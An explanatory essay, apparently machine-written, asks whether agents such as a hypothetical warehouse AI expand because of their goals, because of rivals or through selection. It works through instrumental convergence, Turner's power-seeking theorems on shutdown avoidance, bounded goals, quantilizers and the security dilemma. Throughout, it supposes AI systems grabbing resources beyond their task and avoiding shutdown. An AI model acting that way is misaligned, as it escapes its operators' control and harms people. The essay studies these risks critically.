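# Whether expansion comes from an agent's goals or from competition with rivals

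## What it means for expansion to come from goals or from competition

Some agents, including firms, states, organisms and perhaps AI systems, keep acquiring resources long after they have enough for their task. Suppose a logistics company tells an AI system to run one warehouse well, and five years later the system controls a hundred. Someone who sees only the growth could explain it in at least three ways.

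The AI may have expanded because of its own goal. The company meant it to manage one building, but in training it learned to aim for moving as many parcels as possible, and a hundred buildings move more parcels than one. In that case, it would have expanded even if there were no other operator in the country.

The AI may instead have expanded because it feared a rival. In this version, it cares only about its one warehouse, but a competitor is buying nearby sites and signing exclusive contracts with the trucking firms. An AI that expects to lose its trucks next year has a good reason to buy the trucking firm this year, then the depot that firm depends on, and so on.

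Expansion could also happen without any system wanting to grow or fearing its rivals. Suppose a hundred owners each install a warehouse AI, and the systems happen to differ in how much of their earnings they put into new sites. Owners shut down the systems that fall behind and hand their buildings to those that grew. After enough rounds, one system runs all hundred warehouses because the slower-growing systems have been removed, even though no AI ever changed its behaviour.

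The explanations call for different remedies. If the AI wanted more, the company has to correct the AI's goal. If the AI feared a rival, a secure long-term trucking contract might be enough. If owners kept replacing the slow growers, neither step would help for long, because later rounds of replacement would bring the fast growers back. The company cannot tell from behaviour alone which case it faces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that developers reward a system for what it does and know little about why it does it. A wide variety of goals can produce the same conduct.

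### Terms

Expansion means continued growth in the resources, territory, copies or influence that an agent controls. A warehouse AI that leases a second building to clear a holiday backlog and then gives it up has not expanded in this sense. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly defines artificial agents as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. "Agent" in a looser sense also covers bacteria and firms, which act and grow whether or not they believe anything.

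A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants only because it helps achieve another goal, like trucks for the warehouse AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that a few instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. He called this claim instrumental convergence.

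A bounded goal is a final goal that a limited amount of resources, time or effort can fully satisfy. The human want for oxygen comes close. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air do not stockpile canisters. This example comes from *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. "Run this warehouse well" looks like a bounded goal, but "move as many parcels as possible" does not.

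The everyday word "competition" covers two processes. In a strategic response, an agent keeps the same goals but changes its behaviour because of what it expects from its rivals. In selection, the make-up of a population changes because some types survive, grow or multiply more than others, which can happen without any agent expecting anything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows for both in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), where he suggests that competition needs some way of searching over strategies, either "intentional strategizing by agents" or natural variation followed by selection.

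*Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of agents built on large language models, draws a similar distinction. It counts an action as power-seeking if it aims mainly at control, influence or resources beyond what short-term survival requires, and as self-preservation if it aims mainly to avoid an imminent loss such as starvation. By these definitions, an attack by an agent that already has plenty of resources is power-seeking, even if the agent wants only its own safety and attacks because it expects its neighbour to strike next month. An attack with that motive would be a strategic response.

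Two last terms describe how power is distributed. A multipolar world has several independent powers, none able to overrule all the others. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), that agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton may contain many agents that pursue their own ends, so those agents may still compete with each other even though the top agency has no rivals.

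### Three tests

Three changes to the warehouse case, made one at a time, help to separate the mechanisms. Removing the rivals while keeping the goals shows the effect of goals, since competition can't explain any growth that remains. Changing the goals while keeping the rivals shows the effect of strategic response. If an AI that loves parcels and an AI that loves tidy shelves both buy the trucking firm, the threat to the trucks is a better explanation than either AI's goal. Keeping both goals and rivals, but stopping anyone from replacing or copying agents, shows the effect of selection. The table gives the results to expect if a single mechanism caused all the expansion.

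| Source of the growth | Remove rivals, keep goals | Change goals, keep rivals | Keep both, stop replacement and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Growth continues | Growth rises or falls with the new goal | Growth continues |
| Strategic response | Growth stops | Growth continues under any goal that rivals could threaten | Growth continues |
| Selection | One agent remains, so there are no types to sort | Growth falls, then returns as fast growers replace slow ones | The mix of types stays fixed |

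Each test can mislead when applied to real cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020) in which AI agents played hide-and-seek and earned points only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them into barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. Barriers serve no purpose without seekers, so the hiders seem to have seized the blocks because of rivalry. But some goals depend on having rivals. Bostrom observes that people accumulate much of their wealth for social reasons, such as status and influence. Someone who wants to be the richest person in town will stop accumulating if everyone else leaves, so by this test their accumulation would appear to come from competition with the neighbours, even though it came from the goal.

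Changing the goals has a different weakness. If resources are useful for nearly everything, agents with very different goals may all expand even when alone. So if agents grow equally whatever their goals, that is evidence of rivalry only if they also grow less once the rivals are gone.

A ban on replacement and copying is hard to apply cleanly because copying is itself a form of expansion. A program that spreads by duplicating itself would stop spreading under the ban, whatever had driven its growth, so the informative measure is growth in resources or territory. The agents should also not know about the ban. Suppose an AI buys warehouses because it fears that its owner will replace it. If it learns that replacement is impossible, it loses that reason to buy more, and its strategic decision to stop would look like an effect of selection.

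The results also need not add up to the total growth. Suppose an AI grows only because it both wants to protect its warehouse and expects a rival to attack. Removing either the wish or the rival stops all the growth. The growth then can't sensibly be divided into percentages from goals and from competition, although the tests still correctly show that either change would stop it.

### Selection as the history of a goal

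Selection may also be how the agent came to have its goals, so "goals or selection" can be a false choice. Biologists have long had a way to describe this. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started its migration on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes and called them equally legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals, and the screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution. The days had grown short enough to make the warbler ready to leave. A cold air mass passed over that day.

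Mayr called the bird's physiological state, the shorter days and the drop in temperature the proximate causes. The ultimate causes were the lack of winter food and the genetic disposition, which natural selection had built into the species over many thousands of generations. A complete explanation needs both, and Mayr thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that one side was discussing proximate causes and the other ultimate ones.

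The warehouse AI's goal of moving parcels is also a proximate cause of its growth. If owners spent years discarding systems that lacked this goal, their choices are an ultimate cause, and both explanations are true. If an AI keeps expanding after its last competitor has gone, we can conclude that its present goals are sufficient for growth, but not whether past competition gave it those goals. Similarly, if someone stocked New Hampshire with insects all winter, the warbler would presumably still fly south that autumn, because its response to short days would be intact.

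How much this matters depends on what the selecting environment favoured. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), traces human values to Malthusian competition, the struggle that follows when populations outgrow their resources. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise treats the desire for domination as typical of systems that evolved by natural selection, but argues that AI systems are the opposite of selfish or competitive because people select them for being useful. That inference also depends on the assumption that usefulness and growth do not go together, yet a warehouse AI that triples its owner's business is very useful to the owner.

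An observer also cannot tell from an agent's behaviour how the agent acquired it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a capability evaluation in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, each in an isolated computing environment, worked on cybersecurity tasks. Investigators documented refusals, restraint and some cooperation that did not benefit the agents giving help. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cautions that these observations do not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

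Mayr's distinction has critics, though they mostly object to how he used it. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) reassessed it after fifty years in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*. Niche Construction's *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes* accepts that the two kinds of cause answer different questions but objects to Mayr's strict separation of them. The warehouse example supports this objection, because an AI that buys trucking firms out of fear changes which other AIs can stay in business. A proximate cause in one agent then becomes part of the selective environment of the rest. André Ariew's *Ernst Mayr's 'ultimate/proximate' distinction reconsidered and reconstructed* (2003) keeps a version of the distinction as a contrast between dynamical and statistical explanations. On that reading, an AI's goals and expectations explain why it bought a second warehouse, while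 numbers in the population explain why most surviving AIs are the kind that buy.

### When constraints explain more than psychology

Social scientists face a similar problem with firms, which the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn addressed in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). Rational choice theory explains actions as the best means to an agent's ends, given its beliefs, and most philosophers take it to describe what goes on in people's heads. According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), Satz and Ferejohn regard that psychological reading as optional. They do not deny that mental states exist or can cause action, but they argue that the theory succeeds mostly where the environment leaves little room for choice, so that agents behave as if they were maximizing something, whatever they are thinking.

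Satz and Ferejohn's main example is the theory of the firm, which predicts that firms in a competitive market will maximize profit. Many different combinations of belief and desire inside a firm could produce that result, so an economist can expect the same conduct whoever owns it. Peasants on the edge of starvation also avoid risk whatever their temperaments, because their position forces them to. Satz and Ferejohn compare this with natural selection, because the social environment weeds out psychologies that do not fit its constraints. They consider rational choice theory "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

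In a market with thin margins, an observer could predict much of what a warehouse AI will do without knowing its goals. If the same AI had a monopoly, its goals should matter a good deal more, because it would be freer to act on them. The argument leaves open how competition constrains behavior. A manager who cuts costs for fear of bankruptcy and a manager who survives because she happens to be thrifty both look like profit maximizers, but the first is responding strategically and the second has benefited from selection.

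Andrew Critch applies a related idea to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He tells several versions of a story in which companies that do not automate their decisions fall behind, until automated companies trade mainly with one another and humans lose control. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same. The stories are illustrations, so they cannot show that markets would behave this way. Critch's stronger point is that explaining the outcome by the agents and explaining it by competitive pressure are "not contradictory", though the first suggests giving the agents better preferences and the second suggests lowering the pressure.

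### Bounded and unbounded goals, with and without rivals

Whether goals are bounded and whether rivals exist are separate matters, which gives four situations. The disagreement is different in each.

| | No rivals | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded goal** | Does the agent stop when it has enough, or keep spending on certainty and safety? | Must an agent that has enough still grow to defend it, and does it survive if it declines to? |
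| **Unbounded goal** | Is further growth always worth its cost? | Do rivals speed up the agent's growth or hold it back? |

Bostrom doubts that an agent with a bounded goal and no rivals would stop once it reached the goal. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had really made 32, provided that doing so had no relevant downside and no alternative was better. The essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* disputes arguments of this type. It argues that agents can maximize a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, without taking over everything, because some valid utility functions have safe properties. The disagreement is about whether a little more certainty is always worth something to the agent, and whether acquiring resources ever means giving up anything it cares about.

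The case for expansion is clearest when an agent has an unbounded goal and no rivals, and it depends on how many resources expansion takes. Bostrom expects a superintelligent singleton to keep spreading through space under a very wide range of final goals if it has self-replicating spacecraft that take few resources to produce. He accepts that an agent without such technology may often find that further growth gains too little to justify the resources.

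The sharpest practical dispute is over AIs that have bounded goals but face rivals. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even an AI that could be fully satisfied may treat humans as a threat, since humans could build a competing superintelligence. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more hopeful about systems that cannot yet overpower their developers. Some unintended wants, such as a high score from a grader, are easy to grant, and an AI that reliably gets them has less to gain from subverting anyone. The paper compares this to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal to eat, so stable societies make sure that people can eat without doing so. Redwood Research concedes that the approach would not hold for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. It also depends on the AI believing the promise, and it addresses only the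 AI's incentives, so a contented AI could still lose ground to less contented ones.

*Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, expects a superintelligence with unbounded goals and rivals to prefer sharing the universe with as few others as possible, ideally none. It is less clear how the superintelligence would act on that preference. Bostrom notes that a late starter may find that competitors have already claimed everything within reach, and he says that strategic considerations between powerful agents complicate his argument in ways nobody yet fully understands. Rivals give a superintelligence a reason to grab territory early, but they also occupy territory and fight back, so it may put more effort into expanding and end up with less than it would have gained alone.

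## How an agent's goals can make it expand when it has no rivals

Suppose the warehouse AI has no rivals in the country. No competitor bids for its trucks, and no owner compares it with faster-growing systems. If it still expands, the reason must lie in its goals and in how resources help it achieve them. An agent with locust-like values, Joe Carlsmith's term for wanting growth for its own sake, will expand because it wants to grow. The reason is less obvious for an agent that wants something else.

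### Why resources help with almost any goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, including acquiring resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to get more, even by taking other people's computers if nothing in its goal counts against that. Omohundro expected the same behaviour from systems with almost any goal, because almost any project goes better with more space, time, energy and matter.

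*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, adds that such systems will want to acquire resources early, both to use them for longer and to stop others from using them. Only the first reason applies to an agent that is alone. If the warehouse AI buys a truck this year instead of next year, it gets an extra year of deliveries, whether or not anyone else wanted the truck.

Bostrom gives more attention to the resources that expansion requires, so he makes an exception for agents that can't expand without using a lot of them. Other supposedly universal means to an end also use up resources. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which is no longer worth the energy needed to maintain it.

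In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro argued that if more resources would help an agent achieve its goal, the agent should try to get more. This is hard to dispute when getting more has no downside. But the argument doesn't show how many goals more resources would help with, or how much an agent would give up to get them.

### The power-seeking theorem on a small graph

Several researchers have tried to answer these questions with mathematics. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built an early model of an agent that moves resources among separate regions of its world. How the agent allocates its resources in one period determines what it has in the next. The best-known results came later, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

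The model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but it may care less about later rewards. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

One of their examples has a fork with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to a room with two places, A and B. The agent can stay in A, but after each step in B it has to go back to A. The right exit leads to a room with places C and D, and the agent can stay in either. Neither room has a way back to the fork.

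Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's ability to do well from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward that the agent can collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward in s, because the agent is already there and cannot control it. The fraction in front converts the total into reward per step.

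Suppose each place's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in the better of two places, and the higher of two rewards averages 2/3. From place A in the left-hand room, the formula gives (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.58 for a very patient agent. This is lower than 2/3 because the agent can collect B's reward only every other step.

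These scores alone don't establish which way the agent will go, so Turner and colleagues counted the reward functions that favour each direction. Suppose the rewards are 5 at A, 9 at B, 1 at C and 2 at D. A patient agent goes left and alternates between A and B, for an average of 7. If the two rooms exchange rewards, C has 5 and D has 9, so the agent goes right and stays in D for an average of 9. The same exchange works on every set of rewards that favours going left, because the agent can do everything in the right-hand room that it could do in the left-hand one. Each arrangement that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so among all the ways of distributing the same rewards over the places, going right is best at least as often as going left. This is the sense of "most reward functions" in the theorem. By a similar count, agents that maximize their long-run average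 reward tend to avoid shutdown, since it is only one of several places where they could end up.

The proof requires a finite number of states and an agent that always knows where it is and always follows the best policy. One branch must also contain a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

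A more important limitation here is that the theorem is about keeping options open, whereas expansion means acquiring resources. A warehouse AI that resisted every attempt to turn it off but never leased a second building would be consistent with the theorem. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the result extends to resources, for agents with γ close to 1. This is plausible because money and energy are useful for many things, but buying a second warehouse also uses up money that could have been spent on something else.

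They also show that moving to a more powerful position is not always the best choice. In another of their graphs, one road leads to three resting places and the other to only two of those three. With random rewards, the first road has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. Yet the first road is the best choice only a third of the time, when the extra resting place is the best of the three. Otherwise, the second road is a shorter route to the best place.

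### Positions that power cannot rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney tried to avoid relying on the special features of Markov decision processes. His agent maximizes expected utility in a decision tree, where choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Roughly, the wider this set is, the more power the agent has. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He excludes only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.

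Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the wider position, though it may be indifferent between the two. For example, a warehouse AI with no preferences about colour gains nothing from being able to paint its trucks green. If the wider position extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly prefer it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power come close to this because they raise an agent's chances at whatever it attempts, but Tarsney admits that treating them this way takes a good deal of idealization. He also considers definitions that ignore which particular outcomes the agent can influence. These definitions allow more positions to be ranked, but they only support claims about which choice is more likely.

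Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so these definitions may all fail to rank them. Tarsney proves that no cleverer definition would solve the problem. In the four-outcome case of his proof, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one will rule out the bad one, because the other option leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise that outcome's probability, since a 1/2 chance is better than 1/3. Without some idea of which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which option a random agent will probably choose.

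An agent with a bounded goal is like the one that is easy to please. It finds most futures acceptable and wants enough control to avoid the few bad ones. If it grows, we should expect it to buy things like spare generators and backup depots rather than capacity for more parcels.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence has more predictive value when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach. Whatever an agent wants, no position is better for it than being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. He thinks convergence may have little predictive value in a world of many competing powers. His positive results therefore apply best to an agent without rivals, provided its technology gives it something close to absolute power. Even then, he makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good, which could result from a bounded goal, and for cases where seeking power, such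 as by expanding, has large downsides for the agent.

### Whether a useful thing is a thing the agent will pursue

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step. He separates Goal Realization, the claim that power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power. Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence goes from the first claim to the second within one sentence. A much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that these agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

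Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, a warehouse AI might want to move parcels and also want the woods next door left alone. More land would help it move parcels, so Goal Realization holds for land, but the AI might still never buy the woods.

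A defender of the older argument can reply that an AI may lack such scruples. Thorstad answers that language models already show considerable moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Turner (2022) had already argued in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that a model can recognise several values at once, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it had the means to act.

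Thorstad also has two objections to the counting in Turner and colleagues' theorem. In one, he replaces the single shutdown state in their graph with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers would then be able to remove the danger by telling their AI about Dreamland. Anyone who finds this absurd will probably reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But then the number of states in a region is a poor guide to whether the agent will go there, and the original argument relied on that number.

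I think this objection is largely right about the counting, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, because resources do more than add states to a model. A second power supply helps with many projects, however finely the model divides up the world.

The other objection is that counting rearranged rewards doesn't show which rewards an agent is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were exchanged, he would rob her. If he also lists blackmail and murder, most rearrangements of his values favour some crime, but that makes him no more likely to commit one. His upbringing made some values much more probable than others, and an AI's training may do the same. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that rewards which avoid bad power-seeking may be hard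 to find. Their theorem is most informative when we know nothing about how an agent got its goals, so it is less informative for an AI's developers, who know something about this.

### Four kinds of bound

A designer who wants a lone AI to stop growing could limit the amount it wants, the period it cares about, the region it cares about, or the effort it spends.

Suppose an agent needs 100 units of some resource. With exactly 100 units, it still fails one time in ten, perhaps because some units turn out to be faulty. Every ten spare units halve the chance of failure, so with r spare units the chance is

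0.1 × 2^(−r/10).

The agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, and values nothing beyond success. Ten spare units reduce its chance of failure to 5%, and 100 reduce it to about 0.01%, but the chance never reaches zero. If spare units are free, each additional one helps a little, so the agent never stops acquiring them. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips behaves the same way.

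Now suppose that each spare unit costs the agent 0.001 in utility. Its expected utility becomes

1 − 0.1 × 2^(−r/10) − 0.001r.

The 28th spare unit reduces the chance of failure by about 0.00103, slightly more than it costs, while the 29th would reduce it by about 0.00096, slightly less than it costs. The agent therefore stops at 28 and accepts a 1.4% chance of failure. The stopping point depends on the cost of each unit.

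| Cost of each spare unit | Spare units acquired | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 28 | 1.4% |
| 0.0001 | 61 | 0.15% |
| One trillionth | 327 | About 1 in 70 billion |
| Nothing | No limit | Approaches zero |

Because the goal is capped, all possible spare units together are worth at most 0.1 to this agent, which is its chance of failure. If it instead gained 0.01 from every extra unit without limit, it would keep acquiring units forever, even though it gave up 0.001 for each one. But the cap stops its growth only if acquiring units also has some downside for it.

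Even a tiny cost stops the agent quickly here, because each spare unit is worth much less than the one before. Suppose instead that r spare units reduced the chance of failure to 10/(100 + r), which also starts at one in ten but falls more slowly. At a cost of 0.001 per unit the agent would add none, and at a cost of one trillionth it would add more than three million. We can't tell how far a satisfied agent will expand without knowing how quickly extra safety gets harder to obtain. Bostrom expects the cost of resources to keep falling as technology matures, so he thinks a superintelligence might go on adding safeguards indefinitely.

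The drawback must also matter to the agent. If the agent uses up steel it has no other use for, it has given up nothing. A real drawback could be damage to something else it values, like the woods next to the warehouse, or a risk that the expansion causes an accident.

Suppose the warehouse AI cares only about deliveries made before Friday. It has no reason to build a depot that will open next year or to keep anything after Friday. It may still take over every truck it can reach on Thursday, so a deadline prevents long-term expansion better than it prevents a short burst. The deadline also has to apply to what the AI cares about. If the AI must finish its work by Friday but cares whether the parcels are intact in fifty years, it has a reason to leave guards and reserves behind.

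Caring less about the future is different from having a deadline. Bostrom considers whether an agent that discounts the future exponentially would eventually stop sending out self-replicating spacecraft. The benefit of a launch 100 million years from now is worth almost nothing to the agent today, but so are the resources the launch would use. The discount shrinks both by about the same factor, so the launch can still be worthwhile when the time comes. Extreme impatience does make a difference. In Turner and colleagues' example with random rewards, an agent that looks only one step ahead is as likely to go left as right.

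**Region.** Bostrom argues that an agent that cares only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos, for instance to build computers that work out how best to run the planet, or to build defences around it. Defences would be useful even without rivals, because asteroids would still be a danger. Limiting the region an agent cares about, much like limiting the amount it wants, therefore makes distant resources less valuable to it, but the agent leaves them alone only if they aren't worth the effort of collecting.

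A goal that limits effort gives an agent a direct reason not to expand. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would limit its own growth. But the limit has to include the work of everything the agent sets in motion. Otherwise, an AI that wants to spare itself effort could build a helper that has no such wish. In his talk, Omohundro predicted a similar workaround, in which an AI given a revulsion to changing its own code might build proxy agents.

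Turner tried a related approach called attainable utility preservation. The agent earns reward for its assigned task and loses reward for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. If the warehouse AI bought a power station, it could do many things it couldn't do before, so it would lose reward even if nobody had thought to prohibit power stations. In small grid worlds, and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, these agents behaved conservatively. The approach worked in the grid worlds even when the other tasks were random. Turner does not claim that it reliably stops AI agents from seeking power, and these environments are far simpler than an economy.

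### Agents that do not look for the best plan

The agents discussed so far choose whichever plan they expect to be best, but a satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. Suppose the agent in the spare-units example wants a 95% chance of success. Ten free spare units would satisfy it, whereas a maximizer would keep collecting more.

A satisficer whose goal is to have at least ten spare units would also accept a plan that gives it ten thousand, because its goal sets no upper limit. If it picks at random from all the acceptable plans, it may well pick a big one, since ten is only one of the many amounts that meet the goal. Its designers could tell it to take the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, or to consider small plans first and stop at the first one that works. Either rule would help, but only by adding a preference for small plans that satisficing alone does not provide.

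Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another kind of agent, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that its designers have reason to trust, such as the actions a human would take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. An action with base probability p is chosen with probability p/q if it is in the top fraction, and with probability zero otherwise.

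Suppose one human manager in 100,000 would respond to late deliveries by buying every trucking firm in the region. If the warehouse AI draws from the top 1% of managers' actions, it will do the same at most one time in 1,000, however much its utility function favours the purchase. A maximizer might do it every time. *When to use quantilization* reports Taylor's proof that quantilizing gets the most utility possible when designers must limit how much more likely any action becomes.

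The choice of q sets the trade-off. *When to use quantilization* points out that the agent imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and behaves more like a maximizer as q shrinks.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) found a similar benefit for agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. It measured regret, the shortfall from the best reward an agent could have earned. When only a small fraction of states were corrupt, an agent that chose at random among highly rewarded states had an average regret close to 0, while agents that pursued the highest reward could have a regret close to 1.

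*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it is unclear how designers should estimate how far to trust the base distribution or decide how much risk to accept. It also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds new agents. Building an unrestricted successor is itself an action, so a quantilizer should rarely do it if human managers almost never do, but the risk accumulates over many decisions. An AI with a one in 1,000 chance of building such a successor at each decision has about a 63% chance of having done so after 1,000 independent decisions. Designers could instead have it quantilize once over complete long-term plans, but then they would need a trustworthy distribution of such plans.

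Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that agents don't have to be optimal to tend to seek power. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A ghost can kill the player immediately, or the player can survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent has to stay alive to reach the ending it values most.

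The general condition is that the decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect its choices. Suppose each setting that leads the agent to die can be rearranged into n different settings that lead it to survive, and no two of the settings that lead to death share any of these rearrangements. Then, among the rearrangements of any given setting, at least n times as many favour survival as death. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The proof doesn't require the agent to pick the best option, and Turner's thesis also applies the result to satisficers and quantilizers.

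The condition also covers an agent that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three endings at random. This agent survives two times out of three because two of the endings involve survival, so a tendency to survive can appear without any goal behind it. Thorstad's objection about rearranged values applies here too, since the theorem is based on a count of settings, not an estimate of which ones developers will choose.

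Turner and Tadepalli's counterexample is a stubborn agent that goes to the ghost whatever its settings, so nobody would want to use it for anything else. They suspect that more useful training methods will also be more retargetable, because people want to direct a general-purpose AI to different tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that developers will make their systems stubborn about everything.

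The designers could still try to build a system whose users can change its tasks but not its limits on expansion. A quantilizer partly does this. Whatever utility function its users give it, the probability that it buys up the trucking firms never exceeds p/q. But this protection depends on the base distribution. If the designers build that distribution from the decisions of managers at fast-growing companies, buying trucking firms may not be rare.

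## How rivals change what an agent with limited aims should do

Suppose the warehouse AI would not expand beyond its one building if it were alone. Then another operator opens across the road. Nobody is going to replace either system, and neither system's goals will change, so if the AI now expands, it is because of what it expects the other operator to do.

### The security dilemma

In 1903, W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for the British government about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built railways, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. That was still better than letting Russia build alone, so Nicholson favoured the railway. *Cooperation Under the Security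 Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that the memorandum left out the possibility that neither country would build.

The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the householder without endangering anyone else, but a navy big enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended. Similarly, when the warehouse AI signs an exclusive contract with a trucking firm, it secures its own deliveries but puts its neighbour's at risk.

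Jervis starts from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit, but the stag escapes if anyone leaves his post. So a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit should chase one himself, even though they would all prefer the stag. States face further difficulties. A government that is satisfied today can't bind its successors, who may want more. States also often try to protect what they have by controlling land or supplies outside their borders. Jervis gives this as part of the explanation for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. This motive would have disappeared if some authority could have guaranteed access to the supplies.

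Expansion of this kind can create a need for more expansion. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new area Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that those gateways kept getting further from India. The warehouse AI follows the same pattern when it buys first a trucking firm and then a depot.

How far an agent should go to guard against a rival depends partly on what happens if it trusts the rival and is wrong. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about disturbances on the Continent because, as an island, it would have time to respond after an aggressor showed its intentions. Austria, which had strong neighbours on every side, would already be in grave danger by then. It therefore claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of smaller states, which Britain rejected. Jervis explains this disagreement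 by the two states' geographical positions, without assuming that Austria was greedier.

### How much a limited stake is worth defending

A simple model of a contest shows how much an agent should spend on protecting itself. The agent has holdings that are worth V to it. A rival spends y on trying to take them, and the agent spends x on defence. The agent keeps its holdings with probability x/(x + y), so its expected payoff is

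V × x/(x + y) − x.

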